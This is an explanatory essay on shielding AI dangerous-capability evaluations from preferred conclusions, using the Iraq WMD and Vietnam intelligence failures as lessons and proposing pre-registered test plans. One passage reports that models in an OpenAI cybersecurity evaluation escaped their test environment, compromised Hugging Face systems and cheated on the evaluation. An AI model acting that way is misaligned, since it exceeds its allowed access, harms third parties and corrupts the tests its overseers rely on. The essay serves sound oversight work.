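# Protecting dangerous-capability evaluations of AI from decisions that have already been made

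## What the evaluations decide and who wants which answer

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The companies that build the most advanced models, government institutes and independent organisations all run these tests. The results inform decisions about whether a company trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. Because the stakes are high, people with power over an evaluation often have a preferred conclusion, meaning an answer they want before the evidence is in. Most obviously, a company may want to hear that its model is safe. But some people gain from hearing that a model is dangerous, and their pressure can spoil an evaluation just as badly.

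Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem for decades. Their analysts assess threats for officials who may already have chosen a policy, and scholars and former officers have written a good deal about how this distorts the analysts' judgements. Their lessons apply only partly to AI, because an AI developer, unlike an agency counting another country's missiles, builds the model that it tests and reports on.

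### From a test to a release decision

If the worry is that a model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus, testers can ask two groups of non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and let only one group use the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, describes a similar study. Non-experts with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about one in three of the group with the model would have.

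Staff then compare the model's measured ability with a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Developers publish their thresholds, and what follows when a model reaches one, in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If the staff conclude that the model has not reached the threshold, their judgement is called a rule-out, and the release can go ahead with the safeguards already in place. If they conclude that it has, the company must add protection (such as filters on biological questions or access only for vetted users), delay the model, or break its own policy. Pressure can most easily sway the staff's judgement when the evidence leaves them unsure.

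The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card. It publishes the card with the model, so outsiders read it after the company's leaders have decided to release the model. The developer may also write a risk report, in which it argues more fully, with evidence, how much risk its models pose.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages. Organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk in the first stage, before anybody identifies or analyses a risk, and apply them in the fourth. This order matters because an organisation that starts with a launch date and chooses a criterion to fit it can go through every stage and only confirm its plan.

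A model can do harm before it is released, so a warning sign can require a decision well before anyone discusses a launch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to one timeline that CSIS relays, models in training had coordinated exploits over shared infrastructure some weeks earlier, and OpenAI had patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training.

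### Who tests, and what each may want

The developer's own staff usually have the fullest access to the model. Their employer wants to release the model, and a finding that rules out dangerous capabilities spares it the cost and delay of extra safeguards. But a company can also benefit from an alarming result, because a model judged too dangerous for general use sounds very powerful, and the result can support rules that burden smaller rivals more. Some employees may hope that a high score will slow an AI race they dislike.

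Outside assessors, from commercial firms to academic groups, depend on developers for access and sometimes for payment, which gives them a reason not to offend. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some of an employee's access, feel this pressure more strongly. Outside assessors also compete for attention and grants, and a clean result rarely makes news. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that worrying results can build support for safety requirements and for limits on development. They consider this a legitimate use of evaluations, and it is, but it also gives anyone who already favours such limits a reason to want worrying results.

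Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, work for states with their own policies. A government that wants its AI industry to win, or wants its cyber defenders to have a new model quickly, may prefer a mild finding. Wanting to help defenders is respectable, and CSIS argues against over-restricting models with hacking skills because the same skills find and repair flaws. A security ministry that seeks a bigger budget or tighter controls may prefer a severe finding.

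Fear of blame also influences assessments, and not always in the same direction. In *Politicization and Advantage*, Warner (2019) recounts that Henry Kissinger believed CIA analysts of the Vietnam War leaned towards pessimism because a hopeful forecast that failed would damage them, while a gloomy one carried little risk. George W. Bush wondered whether the agencies had underestimated the threat from Iran in 2007 because they were anxious not to repeat their 2002 mistake about Iraq's weapons. Both men had policies to defend, so their suspicions are weak evidence about the analysts. Still, the incentive Kissinger described would apply to an AI evaluator. Clearing a model that later helps someone kill would be ruinous, while flagging a harmless one would cause the company some delay. The second error may also never come to light, since the added safeguards will seem to explain why nothing happened.

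These are incentives, and an incentive does not prove that anybody gave in to it.

### How a preferred conclusion gets into the result

A decision that has already been made often influences an evaluation through the choice of question. CSIS discusses the protocol study alongside a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 frontier models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task at the bench. Both results can be right, because someone who can write a protocol may still be unable to grow a virus. But a company that hopes to rule out a dangerous capability will cite the laboratory trial, and a campaigner will cite the protocol study. CSIS wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, and what that actor already has, which would at least show readers which question the evaluators chose.

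The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, the most senior US analytic body, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. Curlee (2026), writing in *What They Want to Hear* as the official who passed on the request, says that it matched, nearly word for word, the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The council answered that Venezuela's government had not directed the gang to do so.

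Whoever commissions an evaluation can influence its result by choosing the tester, without interfering later. They might choose a team with little biological expertise, or one whose views on AI risk are well known. Curlee counts installing leaders who will deliver the desired answer as direct manipulation, in the same class as demanding a changed conclusion.

Elicitation is harder to police. It is the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and a team that does too little of it can report a low score in good faith. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model),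 and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Success on a task proves that a model has at least that much ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on ability, though for misuse by people, testers need only draw out more of the model's ability than an attacker could. That is feasible in principle if, for example, the testers can train the model further and attackers cannot obtain it. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met even this standard. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and shortened testing or a tired team can produce that finding without any instruction from superiors.

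Checking can also be one-sided, with staff looking for bugs in a test only when they dislike the score. Pillar's *The Perils of Politicization* describes how John McCone, the director of the CIA under President Kennedy, sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and instructed the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it. Some months later, events had borne out the original draft, and McCone apologised. Unequal checking is not always a fault, though. Because a failed task proves so little, testers have good reason to push harder after a low score than after a high one. Their effort should raise suspicion when it follows somebody's wishes and the logic of the test calls for effort elsewhere.

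Even when a test is honest, a summary can misrepresent its result. "No significant effect in one trial of mid-2025 models" can become "no effect", which understates the risk. A summary can also overstate the risk by reporting better odds of writing a protocol as better odds of building a weapon. Pillar argues that politicians and officials seldom need an outright falsehood, because they can mislead through selection, emphasis and innuendo.

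The most direct method is suppression. In March 2005, when Curlee was a junior analyst in Baghdad, a general sat down at her laptop an hour before a call with the president and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. She printed what was left. In the same way, a developer can omit a failed safety test, and an advocate of tighter rules can withhold a study that found no danger.

### Politicization: orders, hints and self-censorship

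Scholars of intelligence call this politicization, though they define the term differently. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, defines it as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences", whether by analysts who slant their findings to suit their own views or by officials who pressure analysts. Richard Betts, who wrote *Enemies of Intelligence*, accepts a benign sense of the word, which is packaging an assessment so that it engages policymakers' concerns. In a passage that Warner quotes, Betts objects to letting policy interests, preferences or decisions "determine" the judgement.

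Applied to AI, that line means a product team may tell testers which threats matter, ask for an answer by Friday, and attack a weak argument, but may not decide the answer. An analytic judgement is politicized when it is shaped by what its customers or superiors want, whether they order it, hint at it, or the analysts anticipate it. If Betts is right in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization* that the main value of intelligence often lies in telling leaders what they do not want to hear, politicization sacrifices that value.

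An order is the easiest form of manipulation to recognise. In 1967 General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, cut the estimates of enemy strength to show progress, over the objections of a CIA analyst. Curlee thinks such direct manipulation is perhaps the rarest form, because it leaves evidence. Pillar adds that it often fails, because everyone can see the breach and the analyst is the one acting properly.

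People can hint at the answer they want through repeated requests, their choice of questions, and decisions about who gets access to whom. Curlee gives an example of pressure to overstate: in the 1970s, the Nixon and Ford administrations kept pushing for harsher judgements of the Soviet nuclear arsenal without giving an explicit directive. People who give in to hints can tell themselves that they were merely persuaded.

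In Pillar's account, most politicization requires neither. Analysts know what their superiors want to hear from meetings, reactions to earlier work and public speeches, and they know that an annoyed superior can shut them out or end their careers. An AI company's testers know the launch date in the same way. Punishing one person publicly strengthens the effect on everyone else. The pressure may also come from within the organization. When some 50 analysts complained about altered assessments of the Islamic State at US Central Command, a military headquarters, War on the Rocks noted that the trouble seemed to lie in the command's intelligence hierarchy and not with policymakers.

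Analysts can also skew a judgement to suit their own preferences. From 1965 to 1970 CIA economists wrongly insisted, even as contrary signs accumulated, that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. A later CIA history, which Warner cites, found that some of those involved had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to widen the war. An AI evaluator could easily have equally strong feelings about a pause, or about a race with China.

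A charge of politicization proves little by itself. Warner shows that politicians have used such charges to gain an advantage in policy fights, and Pillar concedes that the official is sometimes right and the analyst wrong. A boss's approval of the answer is a reason to examine how the staff reached it, but not proof that the answer was politicized.

### What a suppressed warning costs the reader

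An invented example shows how much damage suppression does. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The test flags 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, leaving 760 clean reports, 40 of them for dangerous models. A reader who sees a clean report can therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%.

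If the developer suppresses half of all flags and issues clean reports instead, another 80 dangerous models and 40 safe ones get clean reports, and the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous becomes 120 in 880, or about 14%. If the developer suppresses every flag, all 1,000 models get clean reports and the chance is 20%, the same as before the reader saw any report.

| Share of flags suppressed | Dangerous models with clean reports | Safe models with clean reports | Chance of danger after a clean report |
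|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Half | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If a share *k* of flags is suppressed, a clean report multiplies the odds of danger by (0.2 + 0.8*k*) / (0.9 + 0.1*k*). The multiplier is 0.22 with no suppression, 0.63 when half the flags are suppressed, and 1 when all of them are. Readers who do not know about the suppression are even worse off, because they still put the probability of danger at 5%.

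Weak elicitation does about the same harm even when nobody hides anything. If it catches 40% of dangerous models where proper elicitation would catch 80%, then 120 dangerous and 720 safe models get clean reports, and the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is again about 14%.

Exaggeration also makes flags less informative. An honest flag raises the chance of danger to 67% (160 in 240). If testers who want alarm turn half of all clean results into flags, that chance falls to 29% (180 in 620), and readers who notice will start to dismiss real warnings.

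All this assumes that a developer who suppresses a flag publishes a clean report instead. If the developer publishes nothing, and readers know that a report was due, its absence is a warning. Every missing report began as a flag, so the chance of danger is 67%. This is a good argument for making developers promise a report before they know the result.

### Four grades for a safeguard

Companies and agencies have many devices for keeping a preferred conclusion out, from fixed test plans to dissent channels, the formal routes by which a person can record disagreement and have it reach someone with authority. That a rule exists says little about its worth. It is more useful to ask how far its effect travelled. Suppose a tester uses a dissent channel to object that the biology team stopped its elicitation too early. The channel can then earn one of four grades:

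- It changed the judgement or decision. The team tests again and withdraws the rule-out, or the company adds safeguards.
- It reached the decision-maker. The executive who approves the release reads the objection and goes ahead anyway.
- It only left a record. The objection sits in a file, where a later inquiry may find it.
- It had no traceable effect. Nobody can show that the objection went anywhere.

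The grades measure effect, not merit. An executive who reads an objection and overrules it may be right, and a challenge can earn a high grade by talking people out of a sound judgement. Deterrence is also hard to grade. If a manager refrains from pressuring the testers because an outsider will see the raw results, no document records it, so a safeguard that works this way can get an unfairly low grade.

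## Recognising pressure: what the inquiries into Iraq's weapons found

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement, on Iraq's banned weapons. They wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. President George W. Bush's administration was already arguing for action against Iraq, and the estimate helped its case. After American and British troops invaded in March 2003, search teams found no stockpiles or active programmes. The agencies had overstated the danger, erring in the direction the administration preferred. Four official inquiries examined how this had happened.

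### Who inquired, and what they could see

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported first, publishing its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in July 2004. Days later, Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, published a review of Britain's intelligence. The WMD Commission, better known by the names of its chairmen, Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, published its *Report to the President of the United States* in 2005. Sir John Chilcot, a retired official who had sat on Butler's panel, published the last and longest report in 2016.

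| Inquiry | Who set it up | What it examined | What it could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | The senators themselves (nine Republicans, eight Democrats), in June 2003 | The quality of the intelligence, and whether anyone tried to shape the analysis | Over 30,000 pages and more than 200 interviewees, but not the president's daily briefs or the drafts of the estimate's biological section |
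| Butler Review | Tony Blair's government, in February 2004 | The accuracy of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons, and how the government used it | All intelligence reports and assessments, with witnesses heard in private |
| WMD Commission | President Bush, in February 2004 | The agencies' work on Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan, but not how officials used it | Thousands of documents, including some daily briefs, and hundreds of interviewees |
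| Chilcot Inquiry | Gordon Brown's government, in 2009 | Britain's whole involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | About 150,000 government documents and more than 150 witnesses, but no power to compel testimony |

None of these bodies was wholly disinterested. Bush and Blair each appointed a panel to examine an error that had served their case for war, and Brown had sat in Blair's cabinet. A Republican majority in the Senate was reviewing a Republican administration four months before an election.

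The remits of the American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 also left out whether officials had misused the intelligence in public. The Senate committee put that question off to a second phase, which it finished only in 2008. By then Democrats held the majority, and the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

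### An assumption that nobody tested

All four inquiries blamed unchallenged beliefs. Iraq had built chemical and biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had lied about them to UN inspectors. After the war, intelligence agencies discovered that they had also underestimated its nuclear programme. When the inspectors left in 1998, analysts expected Iraq to resume its weapons programmes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this expectation "a hypothesis in search of evidence" and blamed groupthink, in which members of a group conform to what they believe is the consensus.

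Committee staff read the national directives that told the agencies' collectors what to ask human sources about Iraq's weapons, and found no question about whether Iraq had such weapons at all. A former manager on the CIA's Iraq task force said that the agency had tended to dismiss sources who denied the programmes as repeating the official Iraqi line. Sources who reported weapons seemed valuable. As a result, almost no answer could count against the assumption that Iraq had weapons. If a site looked empty, analysts attributed it to Iraqi concealment, and when UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing, many analysts attributed that to the inspectors' inexperience.

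Butler found a similar habit in Britain. Analysts had overreacted to their earlier underestimate, and worst-case judgements had lost their caveats and become accepted wisdom. Chilcot concluded that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agreed Britain's assessments, nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

Analysts also based judgements on earlier judgements, which the senators called layering. In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might hold up to 500 metric tons of agent, much of it new. They based this largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They based that, in turn, on a judgement that the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck might indicate weapons activity. Readers saw the conclusion but not the doubts about the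 judgements behind it. If, for illustration, each of three such judgements had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the chance of all three being right would be 34%.

The agencies had procedures for catching such mistakes, including red teams, but did not use them. They wrote the estimate in under three weeks and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told the senators' staff that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus" anyway. The WMD Commission unanimously told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It wrote that analysts had worked "in an environment that did not encourage skepticism" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005), and that the daily reports to the president seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested.

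### Curveball

The most damaging single source was an Iraqi defector whom the agencies called Curveball. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked as an engineer on seven mobile units for producing biological weapons. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans' translators put his words into German, and American officers translated them into English. From early 2000 the Pentagon's human-intelligence service passed on reports of these interviews, 112 of which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence received. The WMD Commission called it a major failure that the Pentagon service did not even try to validate his reporting.

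His story fitted what analysts already believed. UN inspectors had found notes suggesting Iraq had considered mobile production in the mid-1990s, and specialists thought biological weapons programmes everywhere were moving to smaller, mobile facilities. A State Department analyst told the senators' staff that this made the story very appealing, and called it "kind of like a built-in bias".

Analysts looked for corroboration but accepted very little as enough. Satellite images showed buildings at the sites Curveball had named, and analysts took this as support, although they saw no sign of the mobile plants. They also counted other human sources as confirmation. One was a defector, brought forward by an Iraqi exile group, who had described only mobile research laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that he was unreliable and had invented some of his information, but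 his claims still went into the October estimate and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The State Department analyst said that without Curveball, one could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy suitable components.

The only American intelligence official who had met Curveball before the war was a Defense Department biological weapons specialist on loan to the CIA. When they met in May 2000, Curveball had a terrible hangover, and the specialist later learned that the Germans were unsure whether Curveball was who he said he was. The day before Powell's speech, the specialist read a draft and e-mailed his doubts to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. The deputy chief invited him to talk it over, but reminded him that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball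 said". According to the specialist, the deputy chief then told him that the speech was too far along to raise the matter. Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the world the next day. The Los Angeles Times found that the German officer in charge of Curveball's case watched the speech and was aghast.

Investigators later established that Curveball had not been in Iraq at some of the times he claimed to have worked on the weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The specialist's objection gets the third of the four grades for safeguards because it only left a record.

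The deputy chief told the senators' staff that no policymaker had pressured him, though the e-mail looks like proof of political pressure. He said that he had learned from the newspapers that war was coming, and that he had been trying to calm a friend whose objections his colleagues had already heard many times. If he was telling the truth, nobody had to suppress the warning, because he believed that the decision had been made and that somebody else had dealt with the doubts.

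### What the inquiries said about pressure

No inquiry found that anyone had ordered analysts to change a judgement about Iraq's weapons. The senators found no evidence that officials had attempted to "coerce, influence or pressure analysts" on the subject. The WMD Commission blamed the errors on scarce intelligence and poor analysis. Butler found no deliberate distortion, and no sign that policy concerns had influenced the British committee's judgements. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the government's published dossier on Iraq's weapons.

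These findings are good evidence against direct orders, which leave witnesses and documents. They are much weaker evidence against hints, or against analysts anticipating what was wanted, partly because of how the investigators looked. The Senate committee's chairman appealed at least nine times for analysts to come forward if they had felt pressure, once at a closed hearing where the agencies' senior representatives sat with the analysts. Staff also asked in interviews, and no analyst said that anyone had pressed them to alter an assessment of Iraq's weapons. But an analyst who feared for their career had a reason to deny being pressured, and one swayed by the general mood would have denied it sincerely.

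One State Department analyst did stand up at that hearing, but his case concerned Cuba. An under secretary of state had berated him for refusing to endorse a line in a speech about Cuban biological weapons, and later asked to have him taken off the subject. The analyst held to his view and kept his post. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said that people there generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders "would not be receptive to", but he could not name an assessment of Iraq that had changed as a result.

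The definition of politicization also mattered. Slate's *The Big Idea* objected that the WMD Commission had followed the CIA in defining it as changing judgements under pressure to reach a particular conclusion. That definition does not cover a manager who never asks for a second look at a convenient source, because the manager has not changed any judgement.

The senators split by party, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Democrats pointed to repeated questioning from the White House and the Pentagon. The CIA's ombudsman, who hears complaints about politicization, had told the committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Republicans replied that policymakers ought to question analysts hard about grave threats, and that CIA staff had admitted that some of their first answers were unsatisfactory. Both sides had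 a point, and legitimate scrutiny and political pressure can look the same in a log of questions.

### Pressure without orders, or an honest mistake

Paul Pillar and Joshua Rovner think the inquiries looked for the wrong thing. Pillar holds that analysts anticipated what policymakers wanted, which had the same effect as orders, and that managers readily approve drafts that support the policy but scrutinise those that do not. He was the agencies' senior officer for the Middle East at the time, so he had first-hand knowledge, but he also had a reason to prefer an account that blames policymakers more. Rovner, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), points out that officials can also reward analysts who respond to hints. He traces the motive to overselling. In Curlee's summary, a leader who has publicly staked their credibility on a threat then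 needs the analysis to match.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), considered the judgement mostly an honest error. He thought the most plausible reading of Iraq's record, its evasions and the scraps of evidence was that it still had weapons. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

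The timing of the assessments gives some support to both Jervis and Rovner. In Jervis's favour, analysts raised their assessment of Iraq's biological programme in December 2000, largely because of Curveball. This was before Bush took office and well before the attacks of September 2001. George Tenet, who led the CIA under both Clinton and Bush, later insisted that the 2002 judgements were consistent with those he had given Clinton's administration, as Warner recounts. He was largely right about the basic belief, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that all the earlier assessments had said Iraq *could* have biological weapons, and that the October 2002 estimate was the first to state flatly that it had them. Certainty increased while the administration was campaigning for war, as Rovner's theory predicts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that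 the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Successive drafts of the estimate might have settled the matter, but Tenet refused to hand over those of the biological section.

Comparing the intelligence on al-Qaeda with the intelligence on weapons favours Jervis. Officials pushed hardest on Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda, yet the analysts largely held their ground there. They were badly wrong about weapons, where witnesses described less pushing. If pressure were the main cause of the errors, one would expect the reverse. Pillar's side can answer that officials wanted a conclusion about al-Qaeda that the analysts doubted, whereas the conclusion they wanted about weapons was one the analysts already believed. Pressure on the weapons question therefore had only to stop people from checking, and nobody would have felt it as a push.

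The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate's nuclear judgement, and a former office director there said that his staff had felt protected from politics. Yet the bureau registered no significant dissent from the estimate's mistaken judgement on biological weapons, which suggests that analysts could make that mistake without political pressure.

Jervis also pointed out that the intelligence services of countries opposed to the war believed Iraq had the weapons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services shared sources. Butler found that a foreign service's reports on biological production, which had come from Curveball, were so flawed that Britain no longer had grounds for believing in recently made stocks. However, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, recalled President Jacques Chirac of France telling him in January 2003 that he did not think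 Iraq had such weapons. Chirac opposed the war, though, so his view suited his policy, just as Bush's did.

Australia is a closer comparison, because two of its agencies worked from much the same American and British reports. A parliamentary committee found in 2003 that the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which advised the prime minister, had become noticeably more certain in September 2002. The Defence Intelligence Organisation stayed more cautious. The committee suspected that ONA had responded to the policy mood, perhaps unconsciously. A second inquiry in 2004, led by former ONA head Philip Flood, found no political influence.

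Jervis seems to be right about the belief itself, which predated the pressure and was shared by people who were not under it. The extra certainty of October 2002 is harder to explain without the political climate. So is the failure to reconsider after November 2002, when inspectors were visiting suspect sites and finding nothing. Their results were new evidence, but by then the government was already sending troops to the Gulf.

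### Signs to look for in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluator will rarely find an order to change a result, and is more likely to find the possible signs of pressure that the Iraq investigators argued over. Each of these signs also has innocent causes, so an outsider should expect to see several of them in honest work.

| Sign | What to check | Why it proves little alone |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to reconsider all push one way | A log of every request for a rerun or rewrite, and the direction in which it would move the result | The first answer may have been poor, and a failed task often justifies more elicitation |
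| Leaders announce a decision before the assessment is finished | The date of a launch announcement or public warning against the date of the final results | Companies plan launches early, and leaders may be relying on sound earlier tests |
| Certainty rises without new evidence | The wording of successive drafts and system cards | Testers may have reread old evidence correctly, or hold evidence they cannot publish |
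| The test plan assumes its answer | Whether any possible result would have counted against the expected conclusion | Narrow questions save effort when the answer is well established |
| Unwelcome evidence gets tougher checks | Bug hunts and exclusions after high scores compared with those after low ones | Some evidence deserves more doubt |
| Managers answer an objection with the schedule | The replies to recorded objections | Someone may have dealt with the objection earlier |
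| People who disagree lose posts or access | Who left the team or stopped attending meetings, and when | Poor work and personal quarrels have the same effect |
| The mistakes all favour one answer | Errors found after publication, sorted by direction | One shared false assumption can cause them all |

An outside reader can check some of these from published documents, mainly the dates, the wording and the direction of known errors. Checking the rest requires internal logs and drafts. If a developer keeps neither, its critics are in the same position as the senators who could not see Tenet's.

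The signs apply equally to people who want an alarming result. Rerunning a biology test after a low score is often good elicitation, but it becomes suspicious if the team never checks high scores for problems, such as an answer key that leaked into the model's training data.

Announcing a decision early is probably the sign of pressure that is easiest to spot and to overrate. Vice President Dick Cheney declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the intelligence estimate was finished. But Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that Congress, not the White House, had asked for the estimate. The senators who wanted it quickly included critics of the administration, so the rush that damaged the work cannot simply be counted as pressure for war.

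One-sided errors are also weaker evidence of pressure than they seem, because a single wrong assumption can produce many of them. Senate Democrats wrote that it was "no coincidence" that the estimate's errors all ran in one direction. If ten mistakes were independent and equally likely to fall either way, the chance that all ten would agree would be 1 in 512. But the agencies' mistakes were not independent, since most followed from the assumption that Iraq was hiding something. A testing team that wrongly assumes a model is weak could likewise make ten errors in the same direction.

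The order and timing of events can strengthen a weak sign of pressure. In 2025 an aide to the director of national intelligence pressed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" its finding on the Venezuelan gang. Such requests are ordinary, but this one sought a change in the direction the White House wanted, and when the acting head refused, Curlee recounts, the director had him walked out of the building. Similarly, if an AI company's testers withdraw a warning soon after an executive's request, and their files contain no new result, the sequence deserves an explanation.

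Suppose, for illustration, that pressure distorts one evaluation in five, and that a given sign of pressure appears in 60% of distorted evaluations and 40% of sound ones. Seeing that sign raises the chance of distortion from 20% to 27%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 46%, but in practice signs are seldom independent. A fixed launch date may lead to an early announcement, repeated requests for an answer and a curt reply to an objection. Treating these as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate the chance of distortion, because they all have the same cause.

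## Fixing the thresholds and the test plan before the results

Outsiders looking for signs of pressure can rarely tell what the testers planned before the pressure began. If testers write down their plan before they see any results, outsiders can easily spot a later change and ask the reason for it. Scientists call this pre-registration. They put their hypothesis, measurements and planned analysis in a dated and usually public record, so readers can compare the finished study with the plan.

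### What belongs in the plan

A plan for a dangerous-capability evaluation needs at least seven entries. The examples below come from an invented test of whether a model could break into corporate networks.

| Entry | Example | What can go wrong if testers leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can one attacker with ordinary programming skills use the model to take over an up-to-date company network? | Someone narrows the question after seeing an unwelcome answer |
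| Model version | The release candidate, with its refusals switched off; any further training means a new test | The company releases a stronger model on the strength of an old result |
| Capability threshold | The model solves at least half of 20 tasks | Staff choose the cut-off after seeing the score |
| Elicitation effort | At least ten attempts per task, with the best available tools | A weak effort produces a low score |
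| Minimum time | 15 working days with the final version | A launch date cuts the testing short |
| Borderline results | Treat the threshold as reached unless the whole margin of error lies below it | Whoever wants the release decides what an unclear score means |
| Who may change the plan | The head of testing, in writing and with reasons; once results exist, only with the consent of someone outside the product team | Anyone senior enough can change it |

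The elicitation entry alone can determine the result. Suppose the model succeeds in 15% of single attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, it fails four times in a row with probability 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so it succeeds at least once about 48% of the time. With five attempts the figure is about 56%, and with ten it is about 80%. If the threshold is 50% and nobody has fixed the number of attempts, whoever chooses between four and five decides whether the model is likely to cross it.

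The right number of attempts depends on the threat. An attacker who can fail unnoticed may try hundreds of times, while one whose first failure alerts the defenders may get only one chance. Testers should also record every attempt, because the 15% may be an average across tasks. A model that always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest gains nothing from more attempts.

With only 20 tasks, chance also affects the result. If the model solves nine, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66% (a 95% confidence interval). One manager could accurately report that the model fell short of 50%, and another that its true rate may well exceed 50%. Under the borderline rule in the table, a rule-out would require five successes or fewer. A company might reasonably find that too strict, or prefer to run more tasks, but it should decide before anyone sees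 the results.

People who can pick the test after seeing the results have a further advantage. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on each of five independent tests, it will score below on at least one of them 83% of the time, so a company that wants a clean result will usually find one. A campaigner who wants an alarming result can use the same method. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of a false alarm on each test, five tests will produce at least one false alarm 41% of the time. The plan therefore has to name in advance the evidence that counts, including softer evidence such as the staff survey that Anthropic used for a rule-out in 2026.

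Fixing the thresholds and test plan in advance should not stop testers from trying harder than they planned. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to reassessing its evaluations as elicitation methods improve. A plan can set a minimum effort and let testers exceed it, provided they also report the score at that minimum.

### How the enemy count in Vietnam stayed below 300,000

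Fixing a limit in advance does little good if someone can still redefine what counts toward it. In the summer of 1967 the American military command in Vietnam put the enemy's strength at just under 300,000, counting regular soldiers, supply troops, guerrillas, village militia (the "self-defense" forces) and political organisers. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had been reading captured enemy documents and thought the command had badly undercounted the irregulars. The documents showed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province, where the command listed about 4,500. Adams came to believe the national total was closer to 600,000, and CIA drafts for a joint estimate put it above 400,000.

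The command's own intelligence staff were also finding more irregulars than they had listed. But the Johnson administration was telling the public that the United States was wearing the enemy down, and a higher total would have been embarrassing. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled Washington to propose leaving the self-defense forces out of the count. He argued that these forces had little military value and warned that reporters would seize on the larger number. In September the head of the CIA's delegation in Saigon, George Carver, reported that General Westmoreland seemed to have given something close to an order to keep the total below 300,000. Within days Carver accepted a compromise, and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, approved it.

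The agencies issued the estimate in November. They put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000, listed the political organisers separately, and gave no number for the self-defense forces.

The command could sensibly omit the militia if it was measuring the enemy's ability to attack. Many of the militia were part-timers, including old people and teenagers, often without proper weapons, and nobody could count them well. Adams replied that the militia laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. Either definition was defensible, but the command changed its definition when the count was about to rise, and its deputy commander had given bad publicity as a reason.

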